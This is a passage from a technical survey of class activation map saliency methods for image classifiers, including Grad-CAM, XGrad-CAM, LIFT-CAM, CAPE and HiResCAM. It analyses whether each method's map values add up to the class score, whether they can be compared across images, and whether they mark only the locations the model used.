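The first part is the conservation error and the second adds up the sensitivity errors. Replacing y by gradients times activations plus the effective bias turns each part into a difference between Σ_ij g_ijk A_ijk and w_k s_k, plus a remainder. In the first part the remainder is ε. In the others it depends on how the gradients of the remaining channels change when channel k disappears. Fu and colleagues saw no direct way to control these remainders through w_k, found them small on their 1,000 images, and left them out. Every difference is then zero if

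w_k = Σ_ij g_ijk A_ijk / s_k

This is an average of the gradients, weighted by each cell's activation. In the two-cell example it is (1 × 2 + 3 × 0)/4 = 0.5, so the map is (0.5, 1.5), which adds up to the correct score of 2. But three quarters of that total is in the second cell, which contributes nothing to the score.

Since w_k s_k equals the channel's sum of gradient times activation, XGrad-CAM has the same total as HiResCAM and Extended-CAM on every image. Its measured error on VGG-16 is 0.051, so the average size of the effective bias is about 5% of the score. The unrectified maps of HiResCAM and Extended-CAM, which Fu and colleagues did not test, have the same error. The effective bias accounts for at most 0.051 of Grad-CAM's error of 0.303, so the covariance term, which comes from averaging the gradients, must average at least 25% of the score.

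Ablation-CAM avoids gradients by setting one channel at a time to zero, running the head again and recording the drop in the score, d_k. The original method uses the weight d_k/y. In the two-cell example, removing the only channel lowers the score from 2 to 0, so the weight is 1 and the map is (1, 3), which adds up to 4. Fu and colleagues tested a modified version with the weight d_k/s_k, which gives a weight of 0.5 and the map (0.5, 1.5). This version meets their sensitivity requirement by construction. Its map adds up to Σ_k d_k, so it conserves the score only if the separate drops add up to the score. On VGG-16 they did not quite do so, and the conservation error was 0.145.

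The modified Ablation-CAM exactly solves the problem that Fu and colleagues set for XGrad-CAM. By the triangle inequality, the quantity they minimise cannot be smaller than |y − Σ_k d_k|, and choosing w_k s_k = d_k for every channel reaches that value. XGrad-CAM solves the simplified problem instead. Consistent with this, its average sensitivity error was 0.008 per channel, or about 4 units of score over VGG-16's 512 channels, while Ablation-CAM's was zero. XGrad-CAM conserves better, however, and is much faster, taking 0.021 seconds per image against 0.735.

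### The rest of the family

The table lists the factor by which each method multiplies A_ijk before summing over channels, and the method's result on the two-cell example, where the score is 2.

| Method | Factor | Map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM, Extended-CAM | g_ijk | 2, 0 | 2 |
| LayerCAM | ReLU(g_ijk) | 2, 0 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | (1/Z) Σ_ij g_ijk | 1, 3 | 4 |
| XGrad-CAM | Σ_ij g_ijk A_ijk / s_k | 0.5, 1.5 | 2 |
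| Grad-CAM++ | Σ_ij ReLU(g_ijk) / (2 + g_ijk s_k) | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score-CAM | exp(m_k) / Σ_n exp(m_n) | 1, 3 | 4 |
| Ablation-CAM, original | d_k / y | 1, 3 | 4 |
| Ablation-CAM, modified | d_k / s_k | 0.5, 1.5 | 2 |
| LIFT-CAM | Σ_ij C_ijk | 2, 6 | 8 |
| LRP-CAM | Σ_ij R_ijk | 2, 6 | 8 |

LayerCAM's map adds up to the score in the example only because no gradient there is negative. LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying them by the activations. If the activations are never negative, its total therefore exceeds that of the gradient-times-activation map by the combined size of the negative products. In the four-cell example from the earlier sections, where the second channel has a weight of −1, LayerCAM's map adds up to 12, while the score is 8.

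Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients, and it multiplies the others by a coefficient that Kim and colleagues state in its general form:

a_ijk = (∂²y/∂A_ijk²) / (2 ∂²y/∂A_ijk² + s_k ∂³y/∂A_ijk³)

For the plain score of a ReLU network, the second and third derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the coefficient is 0/0. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) explains the usual workaround, which replaces these derivatives with squared and cubed gradients. This substitution is valid only if the score first passes through an exponential function. The coefficient then simplifies to 1/(2 + g_ijk s_k), as in the table.

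With this coefficient, the map's total has little relation to the score, even on a linear head. If the gradient is the same positive number throughout a channel and the channel contributes c to the score, the channel's total in the map is Zc/(2 + c), which approaches Z, the number of cells, as c grows. If the final factor also uses the gradient of the exponential, every weight is multiplied by exp(y), where y is the score. For a score of 10, that is about 22,000. Fu and colleagues reported an error above 1 for Grad-CAM++, meaning that on average the map's total differed from the score by more than the score itself.

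Score-CAM multiplies the input image by a normalised, enlarged copy of each channel and runs the whole network on the result. This gives one score m_k per channel, and according to Cai's description the weights are a softmax over these scores. The weights are therefore positive and add up to 1, so the map's total is a weighted average of the channel sums s_k and lies between the smallest and the largest of them. With ReLU activations the total can never be negative, although the score can. Score-CAM fails the requirement that the map add up to the score because its formula does not make the two equal.

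LIFT-CAM comes closer to the idea of conservation, and loses it in the last step. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, which introduced the method, uses DeepLIFT to assign a contribution C_ijk to every activation, relative to a feature map of all zeros. It then adds these up within each channel to get a coefficient α_k. The coefficients satisfy

Σ_k α_k = y(A) − y(0)

so they divide the score among the channels and conserve it in the baseline sense. But the method then multiplies each α_k by the channel's activations, which are already part of the contribution. The map's total is Σ_k α_k s_k. In the two-cell example the only channel has the coefficient 2, the whole score, and the map becomes (2, 6) with a total of 8. Dividing each coefficient by s_k first would restore the total.

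Counting the activations twice also changes the relative values in the map. For the four-cell example with its linear head, the coefficients are 12 and −4, and LIFT-CAM's map is 48, −4, 20 and −8. These values add up to 56, while the score is 8. They also aren't a multiple of the original CAM map, which is 8, −1, 3 and −2, so LIFT-CAM does not reduce to CAM on CAM's own architecture.

In the supplementary material to the LIFT-CAM paper, Jung and Oh prove that LIFT-CAM's coefficients are proportional to the channels' Shapley values when the head is linear. The constant of proportionality is 1 because the weights in a Shapley value sum to 1. For VGG-16's non-linear head, they estimated the Shapley values from 10,000 random orders of the channels and compared them with LIFT-CAM's coefficients on 500 images. The average cosine similarity was 0.980 at the last convolutional layer and 0.879 two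 layers earlier.

Methods based on layer-wise relevance propagation, the backward redistribution of Bach and colleagues, have the same problem. Relevance-CAM takes its channel weights from this procedure. In Jung and Oh's version, LRP-CAM, a channel's weight is the sum of the relevances R_ijk of its activations. If the relevances add up to the score, so do the weights, but multiplying by the activations again changes the total. Jung and Oh state that even the weights don't add up to y(A) − y(0), but give no derivation or measurement. The main LIFT-CAM paper also states that the original Ablation-CAM weights don't add up to this difference. The reason is clear from the formula for those weights. On a linear head, the drops d_k add up to y(A) − y(0), but dividing each by y turns them into fractions of the score.

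### Saturated heads

The effective bias can be as large as the score itself. Suppose the head in the two-cell example computes y = min(8A₁, 2), which a ReLU network can do as 8A₁ − ReLU(8A₁ − 2). With A = (1, 3) the score is still 2, but it stops rising once A₁ reaches 0.25, so the gradient is zero in both cells. Gradient times activation, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM all give the map (0, 0), and the effective bias is 2. A ReLU network can saturate like this only if it has a bias, because without one, doubling the activations would double the score.

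Integrated gradients recover the missing score, as they did for the flat function of Srinivas and Fleuret. Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, apply the method to the feature map and keep the positions separate. With a baseline feature map B, their map is

L_ij = Σ_k (A_ijk − B_ijk) ∫₀¹ g_ijk(B + α(A − B)) dα

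where g_ijk(…) is the gradient at the point in brackets. The values add up to y(A) − y(B) for any head that integrated gradients can handle, with or without biases. In the saturated example with B = 0, the gradient of the first cell is 8 for the first quarter of the path and zero afterwards, so the map is (8 × 0.25, 0) = (2, 0). If the head has no biases and meets Euler's condition, the gradient stays the same along the whole line from zero to A. The integral then gives back the gradient-times-activation map, and the extra computation gains nothing.

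*Integrated Grad-CAM* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) also integrates along a path, but its path runs through images, from a black image to the input. At each step, it combines a channel's gradients over all positions into one number, as Grad-CAM does, and multiplies that number by the change in the activations since the start of the path. It applies a ReLU at every step and integrates the results. This differs from Hamilton and colleagues' formula in two ways that affect the total.

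One is that combining the gradients over positions brings back Grad-CAM's covariance error at every step. The other is that a path integral should multiply the gradient by the rate at which the activation changes, and not by the change so far. Suppose the activations grow in proportion to α from zero. The change so far is then αA, and the average of α over the path is one half, so even a linear head with a single cell would receive half its score. For the saturated example, the printed formula gives

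∫₀^0.25 8α dα · (1, 3) = (0.25, 0.75)

with a total of 1. The printed formula sums the gradients over positions, although the accompanying text speaks of averages. Averaging them would halve the total again.

The experiments by Sattarzadeh and colleagues measured how well the maps locate objects and how the model's confidence changes when only the highlighted pixels remain. None of them compared a map's total with a score, so they don't support the paper's claim that they verify improved completeness. The path also makes the method slower. With 20 steps, it took 54.8 milliseconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

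Hamilton and colleagues tested networks that judge how similar two images are. They compared the sum of each map with the difference in similarity between the real image and a blurred one. On photographs of products from an online shop, the average discrepancy with ResNet-50 was 13.6 for Grad-CAM and 0.02 for the path integral. With MoCo v2, a network trained without labels, it was 0.34 for Grad-CAM and 0.02 for the path integral. A cosine similarity is never larger than 1, so 13.6 is an enormous error. However, little can be concluded from these results about Grad-CAM on classifiers, because gradient times activation adds up to zero when the score is a cosine similarity. The path integral's good result should carry over to classifiers, since its formula gives the correct total apart from the error of approximating the integral with a finite number of steps.

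### A game between grid cells

Cai justifies the gradient-times-activation map differently, using Shapley values. In Cai's game, each player is a grid cell with all its channels, rather than a single channel as in LIFT-CAM, so a player's value can serve directly as the map's value at that cell. The payoff of a group of cells is the head's output when all other cells are zero.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the payoff of every possible group of cells. Cai approximates the payoff by a first-order Taylor expansion around the full feature map. Under this approximation, adding cell (i,j) to any group raises the payoff by the same amount, Σ_k g_ijk A_ijk. The cell's Shapley value is the average of this increase over all orders of adding cells, so it equals the same amount, which is the cell's value in HiResCAM. Grad-CAM instead averages the gradients in each channel. Cai argues that this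 preserves more of the feature maps' content when the gradients are noisy, but accepts that the resulting values may no longer be Shapley values.

Cai also says that the HiResCAM values add up to the payoff of all cells minus the payoff of none, which is true only of the approximate game. On a ReLU head, the map adds up to y − ε, while the exact Shapley values add up to y(A) − y(0). In the saturated example, the exact Shapley values are 2 and 0, but the first-order approximation gives zero for both.

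ShapleyCAM carries the expansion to second order. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the payoff with respect to the activations. The factor for each activation becomes

W_ijk = g_ijk − ½ (HA)_ijk

and the products W_ijk A_ijk add up to Σ gA − ½ AᵀHA. For the squaring head at A = 3, the correction subtracts 9 from 18 and leaves exactly the score of 9. The version of the method called ShapleyCAM-H keeps the factors of the individual cells. Plain ShapleyCAM averages them over each channel and so has Grad-CAM's covariance gap, with W in place of g. Computing HA takes only one extra backward pass.

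On the plain score of a ReLU head, the correction does nothing, because the second derivatives are zero away from the kinks. It cannot repair the saturated example either. Cai applies it to another payoff, which adds the logarithm of the class probability to the score:

U = y^c + ln P_c

Softmax is curved, so the second derivatives matter here. With three classes scoring 8, 5 and 1 and a head without biases, U for the first class is about 7.95. Removing all cells lowers it to ln(1/3), or −1.10, which leaves a difference of 9.05 to distribute. The first-order values add up to 8.15 and the second-order ones to 8.37, so the correction closes about a quarter of the gap between the first-order total and 9.05. Both totals approximate the change in U, which is no longer the class score.

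Cai tested the maps by masking images and did not measure their totals. The metric, Average Drop, is the mean percentage fall in the model's confidence when an image is masked by its own saliency map. On ResNet-50, at the layer before pooling, it was 13.84% for Grad-CAM and 13.85% for ShapleyCAM, both computed with the payoff U.

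## Whether map values can be compared across images, classes and networks

If a map's values add up to the score, a value of 2 means two units of score in every image. A user can then see that the background contributed 2 units in one photograph and 6 in another, or average its contribution over a thousand photographs. But users usually see the map only after rectification and min–max normalisation, which both change the units. The table shows the effect on three invented maps for the same class and network.

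| Image | Raw map | Score | Total after rectification | Map after rectification and normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, −1, 3, −2 | 8 | 11 | 1, 0, 0.375, 0 |
| B | 0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1, 0, 0.375, 0 |
| C | 8, −6, 3, −5 | 0 | 11 | 1, 0, 0.375, 0 |

If the only other class scores 0 on all three images, softmax gives this class a probability of 99.97% for A, 69% for B and 50% for C, yet the three overlays are identical. Rectification removes 3 units of evidence against the class from A and 11 from C, so both totals become 11. Normalisation divides A by 8 and B by 0.8, which removes the tenfold difference between them.

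Normalising without rectifying moves the zero point. A cell that contributes nothing would appear as 0.2 in A and 0.43 in C, so a displayed value of 0.3 indicates support for the class in A but evidence against it in C.

Trained networks show the same effects. In *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024) describe a cat-versus-dog classifier with about 99% accuracy whose "dog" map was stronger for a photograph of a cat than for a correctly classified dog. They propose a common scale based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of map values over a whole dataset, and they keep negative values. A hyperbolic tangent compresses the extremes, so the scaled values are not in units of the score. However, a colour represents the same value in every image.

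Li and colleagues then correlated the sum of each map with the score on eight datasets. For the gradient-times-activation map, the common scale raised the correlation from 0.891 to 0.999 on ImageNet, from 0.686 to 0.999 on cats and dogs, and from 0.457 to 0.999 on MRI scans. The common scale could not correct poor channel weights. On handwritten digits, Grad-CAM's correlation was −0.678 with the usual processing and −0.811 with the common scale, which Li and colleagues attribute to the averaging of gradients. The experiment changed the scale and restored the negative values at the same time, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Correlation is also unaffected by constant factors, so maps whose sums were always twice the score would still have a perfect correlation.

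### Showing only the support for a class

The argument for rectification is that a user who asks where the cat is wants to see the cat, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that removing negative values makes Grad-CAM better at locating objects. But better localisation reveals little about how well a map represents evidence. In the same set of tests, replacing every gradient by its absolute value, which counts evidence against a class in its favour, reduced the localisation error slightly further, from 59.65% to 58.19%. They note that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test barely penalises a map for mixing classes.

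Masking tests have produced mixed results on whether discarding negative evidence helps. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, let negative gradients into their channel weights and found that this version did worse than Grad-CAM on 2,510 images from the Pascal VOC collection. They concluded that positive gradients are critical. Kim and colleagues used the same collection for Extended-CAM, tried a ReLU on the map and on the gradients, and got their best results with neither. The two methods use different weights and enlarge the map differently, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they rule out a general claim that discarding negative evidence improves a map.

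Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, who cite the 2023 journal version of Extended-CAM, criticise the method for clipping negative values to make the visualisation more accurate, but the 2020 preprint reports the opposite.

A drawback of rectification is that it hides the evidence that lowered the score. Li and colleagues point out that a confounder, a feature that misleads the model, becomes invisible if it acts against the class on display. If every value is negative, the ReLU sets them all to zero and the map is blank. Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, in *CAPE* (2024), trained a network to recognise chronic myelomonocytic leukaemia from pictures of single white blood cells. For one leukaemia example, CAM, Grad-CAM and LIFT-CAM all produced blank maps for this reason.

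A model can give a high probability to a class whose map is blank. If two classes score −2 and −5, softmax gives the first a probability of 95%, but its conserving map may be negative in every cell and so look blank when negative values are hidden. A colour scale with white at zero, red above it and blue below it avoids this problem, as long as every image uses the same scale.

### Which output a map should match

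CAM methods usually match a map's total to the class score. Li and colleagues prefer the score to the probability because softmax breaks the simple relation between the map's total and the output. Within one network, maps whose totals match the score can then be compared between images for the same class.

Comparisons between classes or networks need more care, because adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the conserving map of class d from that of class c cancels any such shift. The values of the resulting map add up to ln(P_c/P_d), so a cell with a value of 2 multiplies the odds of class c against class d by e², or about 7.4, for any image and any softmax classifier. When the grids differ, it is better to compare regions than cells, because a 14 × 14 grid divides the same area into four times as many cells as a 7 × 7 grid.

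Probabilities don't divide among cells, although they seem easier to understand than scores. Suppose a network averages the scores from two cells, and class c scores 4 higher than the only other class in one cell and 2 lower in the other. The average difference is 1, which gives c a probability of 73%. Applying softmax in each cell instead gives 98% and 12%, which average 55%. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the exact contribution of each cell to the original probability is intractable, and change the network so that its probability is a sum over cells.

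### CAPE

CAPE replaces the classifier's last step. Let M_ijc be the original CAM value for class c with the class bias added, and M̄_ij its average over all classes. The contribution of cell (i,j) to the probability of class c is

P_ijc = [exp(M_ijc) / Σ_d exp(M_ijd)] · [exp(M̄_ij) / Σ_ab exp(M̄_ab)]

where d runs over the classes and (a,b) over the cells. The first factor is the class probability within the cell, and the second is the cell's share of the model's attention. Summing P_ijc over the cells gives the new class probability, and summing over the classes as well gives 1. No contribution is negative, so there is nothing to clip.

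Each value is now in percentage points, and maps for different classes can be subtracted from one another. In one photograph, CAPE favoured "Siberian husky" over "Alaskan malamute" by 1.9 points. One cell contributed 2.3 points towards the husky, and another cell contributed 1.9 points towards the malamute. Ordinary CAM maps for the two breeds highlighted similar regions. CAPE shows evidence against a class only as support for other classes.

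The new probabilities differ from the old ones, so the layer needs training. Chowdhury and colleagues fit it to an already trained network or train it along with a new one, in both cases using the ordinary classifier's output as a guide. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 74.42% with the fitted layer and to 74.64% with joint training. The fitted layer chose the same class as the original classifier on only 88.1% of images. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore warn against using CAPE to explain the original classifier.

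CAPE's percentages are also not on a common scale across networks. The average confidence on ImageNet's validation images was 79.7% for the original classifier, 46.7% for the fitted CAPE layer and 6.8% for the jointly trained one. A contribution of one percentage point is therefore a much larger share of a typical prediction in the jointly trained version than in the fitted one.

Chowdhury and colleagues added a variant called μ-CAPE for masking tests. It uses M_ijc + M̄_ij without softmax, then rectifies and normalises the result, so the map's values no longer add up to the probability. The table gives the Average Drop in per cent on ResNet-50, where lower is better. CUB is a collection of bird photographs.

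| Method | CUB | ImageNet | Leukaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 21.2 | 12.6 | 17.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.6 | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 20.3 | 13.1 | 20.1 |
| LIFT-CAM | 20.9 | 12.7 | 16.4 |
| Score-CAM | 16.3 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| CAPE, fitted | 22.2 | 17.5 | 27.9 |
| CAPE, jointly trained | 27.1 | 34.7 | 29.9 |
| μ-CAPE, fitted | 15.9 | 12.7 | 16.5 |
| μ-CAPE, jointly trained | 10.3 | 10.7 | 14.1 |

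CAPE, whose map values add up to the class probability, does worse than every older method in the table on all three datasets. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that it concentrates on what distinguishes a class from its rivals and leaves out what they share, such as a dog's torso, so masking everything outside the highlighted region removes much of the object. On ImageNet, the strongest regions of the maps for the top two classes overlapped by 84.4% with CAM and by 11.0% with fitted CAPE. In a test that deletes the highlighted region instead of keeping it, fitted CAPE had the best ImageNet result, with a 59.7% fall in confidence compared with 52.6% for Score-CAM.

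These scores don't measure the benefit of having map values that add up, because even CAPE's maps are min–max normalised before masking, which removes that property. The confidence scores in the CAPE rows also come from a different classifier than those in the other rows.

### Adding up saliency over a dataset

Amounts on a common scale make it possible to study a whole dataset at once. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, did this for the ink that doctors use to mark where they will take a skin sample. They had 12,563 photographs of skin lesions with seven labels. Ink appeared in 48% of the pictures of moles but in 76% of those of actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch, so a classifier could learn to use it. A second network marked the inked pixels, and Pfau and colleagues averaged the saliency over them:

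m = (1/|A|) Σ_(i,j)∈A L_ij

where A is the set of inked pixels and |A| their number. They then averaged m over the images of each class.

They used two saliency methods, competitive gradient times input and Grad-CAM. The pixel values of the first reportedly add up to the model's confidence, a property they call completeness, which Grad-CAM lacks. They reasoned that complete maps can be averaged directly, whereas other maps must first be normalised within the image or across the dataset. However, dividing by |A| turns an amount into a density. If ink accounts for 0.2 of the confidence in two images, but covers 100 pixels in one and 1,000 in the other, m is ten times larger in the first, whereas the plain sum would be 0.2 in both.

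To test the method, Pfau and colleagues also trained a model on images selected so that 66% of each class had ink. The variance between classes in saliency on ink fell from 0.007 to 0.003, as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). Saliency on ink was more clearly related to accuracy. As they included images with higher saliency on ink, accuracy fell for most diagnoses (Kendall's τ = −0.889) and rose for melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth (τ = 0.806). This suggests that the model used ink as evidence for these two diagnoses.

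Images with everything except the ink blanked out gave direct evidence of bias. The model trained on the original data kept its prediction for 52% of them, while the model trained on the balanced selection changed its prediction to "other" for 79%.

Completeness did not provide a common scale for different models. The balanced model and one trained only on inked images did not differ significantly in confidence (P = 0.67), yet their saliency values differed clearly (P < 0.0001). Pfau and colleagues concluded that each model needed its own normalisation, and they used standardised values in their main comparison. If the maps were exactly complete, their totals over whole images would have to follow the confidences, so the property may have held only roughly.

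In CAPE, the map values sum exactly to the class probability by construction, and Chowdhury and colleagues used this to measure how much each part of the image contributes to the leukaemia diagnosis. They trained a network on 220 annotated images to outline the nucleus and cytoplasm, then added up the contributions by region over all test images. With the fitted layer, regions outside the cell contributed 38.4 percentage points to "normal" and 27.0 to "leukaemia" in an average image, about 65% of the total probability. The nucleus contributed 6.5 and 5.9 points respectively.

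The large share from outside the cell could mean that the classifier relies on the background, but the exterior also covers the largest area, and a grid cell there may have part of the blood cell in its receptive field. The details also depend on the training. In the jointly trained version, the nucleus favoured leukaemia by 5.3 points, while in the fitted version it was almost neutral.

### Segmentation and the hyperspectral driving study

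Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues wanted to compare three networks that label every pixel of a road scene as road, road marks, vegetation, sky or other. The networks had the same design but received 1, 3 or 25 spectral channels from a camera that records visible and near-infrared light. A comparison of saliency maps seemed to require conservation, which in their definition must hold for every output pixel (r,s):

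Σ_ij L_ij,rs = y_rs

Here y_rs is the score of one class at that pixel, and L_ij,rs is the contribution of grid cell (i,j) to it. The map for a region M is the sum of the maps for its pixels:

L_ij = Σ_(r,s)∈M L_ij,rs

The total for a region can be correct even when the totals for its pixels are wrong. If a region has two pixels with scores of 3 and 5, their maps could each add up to 4, and the region's total would still be 8.

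Seg-Grad-CAM, the usual extension of Grad-CAM to segmentation, sums the scores in the region and averages the gradients of this sum over the grid. For a single output pixel it is the same as Grad-CAM, so it fails the definition for the same reason. The averaging is especially harmful in segmentation because an output pixel often depends on only a few cells. Suppose one channel has activations of 5, 1, 1 and 1, and an output pixel copies the first cell. Its score is 5 and the gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Seg-Grad-CAM gives every cell the average gradient of 0.25, so the map is 1.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which totals 2. In the driving images, its map for road marks covered nearly the whole scene. The gradient-times-activation map, which leaves out the averaging, was far more plausible.

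Seg-XRes-CAM pools the gradients over small windows and then enlarges the result to the original grid. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues reject it because this also mixes gradients from different positions. They are generally right, but with a window of one cell the pooling does nothing, and the method differs from gradient times activation only in its final ReLU.

They also reject gradient times activation, arguing that it requires a first-order approximation of the network that does not generally hold with max-pooling and concatenation. But max-pooling meets Euler's condition, just as ReLU does, so it is not an obstacle.

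Concatenation is a linear operation, since it only places two sets of channels side by side. The networks in the study are U-Nets, which shrink the image and then enlarge it again, with skip connections that copy early feature maps to later layers. The difficulty is that these connections, like the shortcuts in a ResNet, can carry part of the score past the chosen layer.

Whether a U-Net breaks conservation therefore depends on the layer used for the map. A map from a middle layer leaves out everything that the skip connections carry past that layer. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues made the road-marks map from an early layer that feeds the first skip connection. In a standard U-Net, this layer's output also goes into the rest of the network, so the whole score passes through the layer and the gradient combines both routes. The map should then add up to the score apart from the effective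 bias, which could be large with so many later layers. They base their conclusions on formulas and don't report measured totals that would show how large the bias is.

They compared the networks' activations and weights instead. The last layer computes each class score at a pixel from 32 channels at the same pixel. To find corresponding channels in the three networks, they correlated the channels' weights for the five classes and then inspected the best matches by eye. With only five weights per channel and 32 candidates in each network, some high correlations will arise by chance.

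On test images, the overlap between predicted and true areas of vegetation rose from 89.3% with one channel to 91.9% with three and 94.1% with 25. For "other", it rose from 70.3% to 77.2% and 80.9%. For road marks, the 25-channel network did worst, with 89.3% compared with 91.0% and 93.2%. The activations may explain these differences, because in the 25-channel network they were more uniform across sunlit and shaded vegetation but less sharp at the edges of road marks. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues attribute both effects largely to a preprocessing step that divides each band by the sum of all bands at that pixel. Only the 25-channel network used this step, so the comparison cannot isolate the benefit of the extra channels.

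Activations and weights have no common scale between networks either. In a ReLU network, doubling a channel's activations and halving the weights applied to them leaves every output unchanged. The product of weight and activation also stays the same, and at the last layer these products add up to the score minus the bias. They are the gradient-times-activation values for that layer, which no skip connection bypasses. The map for one output pixel would be trivial, because only the cell at the same position has a value, but the division among channels would not be trivial. Subtracting the products for "vegetation" from those for "other" would show how much each channel contributed to the log-odds between the two classes, in the same units for all three networks.

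## Whether the map marks only places the model used

Most people who see a red patch over a dog's face in a saliency map conclude that the network used the face. This conclusion is justified only if the map has location faithfulness, meaning that it gives zero to every place that cannot affect the score. A map can lack this property even if its values add up to the score, because its highest values can be in places that have no influence on the score. A cell of the grid map cannot affect the score y^c if changing its activations never changes y^c, whatever values the other cells have.

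Game theorists call the same requirement the dummy axiom. A dummy is a player i who adds nothing to the payoff v of any group S of other players, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S). Hamilton and colleagues list the axiom among four that together determine the Shapley value. A player's Shapley value is an average of the amounts by which that player raises the payoff, so a dummy gets zero. Efficiency, which is conservation in the baseline sense, is a separate one of the four axioms.

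Location faithfulness only rules out marks on places the model didn't use, so a blank map satisfies it. The sensitivity requirement of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan guards against missing marks by requiring a non-zero value for any feature that changes the output on its own.

### One weight for a whole channel

In this example, the grid has four cells and two channels. The head is one linear layer with a separate weight for every activation. The weights for the bottom row are all zero, so activations in that row cannot affect the score. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the values for channels 1 and 2.

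| Cell | Activations | Weights | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM | XGrad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.875 |
| top right | 1, 2 | −1, 3 | 5 | 2.25 | 2.125 |
| bottom left | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 3.25 |
| bottom right | 0, 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Total | | | 11 | 10 | 11 |

The score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 11. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which here is its weight. The weights in the bottom row are zero, so HiResCAM's map is zero there. Grad-CAM averages the weights in each channel, which gives 0.25 and 1, and multiplies every activation in a channel by that channel's average. Its map is highest in the bottom right cell, and 70% of the map's total is in the bottom row, which the model didn't use.

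XGrad-CAM has the correct total of 11, but 7 of the 11 units are in the unused row. The two-cell example had the same fault, with three quarters of its correct total on an unused cell. The two axioms of Fu and colleagues constrain the total of the map and the total of each channel, but not how a channel's total spreads over the grid. LayerCAM's map has the opposite fault. LayerCAM replaces the one negative gradient with zero and produces 6, 6, 0 and 0, which marks only used cells but adds up to 12 instead of 11.

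A method that gives each channel a single weight cannot solve this problem, whatever weights it chooses. It computes L_ij = Σ_k w_k A_ijk, so two cells with the same activations always get the same value. If the head uses only one of these cells, the map still has to mark both or neither. This applies to Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM as much as to Grad-CAM.

Draelos and Carin describe the same loss one channel at a time. Each channel's part of a Grad-CAM map keeps the relative sizes of the channel's values, and their signs are either all kept or all reversed. In the head, a channel may count in favour of a class at one position and against it at another, as with the weights of 2 and −1 in the table, but averaging the weights removes this difference.

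Hamilton and colleagues built an example for networks that compare two images. Their function removes the left half of one image's feature map, averages the rest over positions and compares the result with the other image. Grad-CAM's positive values extended from the right half into the left half. A Shapley estimate and integrated gradients on the feature map both assigned zero to the left half.

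They also proved that Grad-CAM matches a one-sample approximation of integrated gradients only if each channel's gradient is the same at every position. They write that Grad-CAM violates the dummy axiom in the typical case where the gradients differ, but a violation also requires a dummy, meaning a cell that has no influence. If a channel has gradients of 2 and 1 in two cells, Grad-CAM gets their proportions wrong, but neither cell is a dummy.

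CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same picture for networks with the original CAM head. Draelos and Carin name ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. Grad-CAM therefore does not mark places the model did not use when it is applied to the last layer of an unmodified ResNet-50. It can do so in networks such as VGG-16, whose fully connected layers have separate weights for each position.

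### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin's guarantee covers networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer. The gradients are then that layer's weights, so HiResCAM's value for a cell, Σ_k w_ijk^c A_ijk, is exactly that cell's contribution to the score. A positive value means the cell raised the score by that amount, and a cell whose weights are all zero gets zero. They compare this to linear regression, where the products of coefficients and inputs fully explain a single prediction.

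For all other networks, including those with several fully connected layers, they say that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM provably highlights only places the model used. For sensitive applications, they recommend either CAM on a network with the CAM head or HiResCAM on a network that ends in one fully connected layer.

If "relevant" means only "able to affect the score", this is more cautious than necessary, because HiResCAM and LayerCAM are location-faithful for any differentiable head. When a cell cannot affect the score, the derivative of the score with respect to its activations is zero, however many layers the head has. HiResCAM multiplies the activations by this derivative, so it gives the cell a value of zero, as does LayerCAM.

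With a non-linear head, the non-zero values are harder to interpret. Suppose a head takes one activation, A, and computes its distance from 2 as y = ReLU(A − 2) + ReLU(2 − A). At A = 3, the score is 1 and the gradient is 1, so HiResCAM gives the value 3. This positive value suggests that the activation supports the class, but setting the activation to zero would raise the score from 1 to 2.

### HiResCAM on photographs

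Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. Both variants end in one fully connected layer without pooling, because with pooling the two methods would have produced identical maps. They trained the networks on 7,087 photographs from an extended version of the PASCAL VOC 2012 collection, which has 20 object classes, and tested them on 1,449 others.

The average L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between Grad-CAM's maps and the locations the model used ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both on ResNet-34. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class by definition, because the proof equates the locations used with the HiResCAM map. The experiment therefore measures how far Grad-CAM's maps are from HiResCAM's, and the case for HiResCAM rests on the proof.

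The distances also don't show that Grad-CAM marked places that had no influence on the score. Training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so all or nearly all cells in an ordinary network of this type can affect the score. Grad-CAM's errors in such a network are mostly errors in estimating how much each cell contributed.

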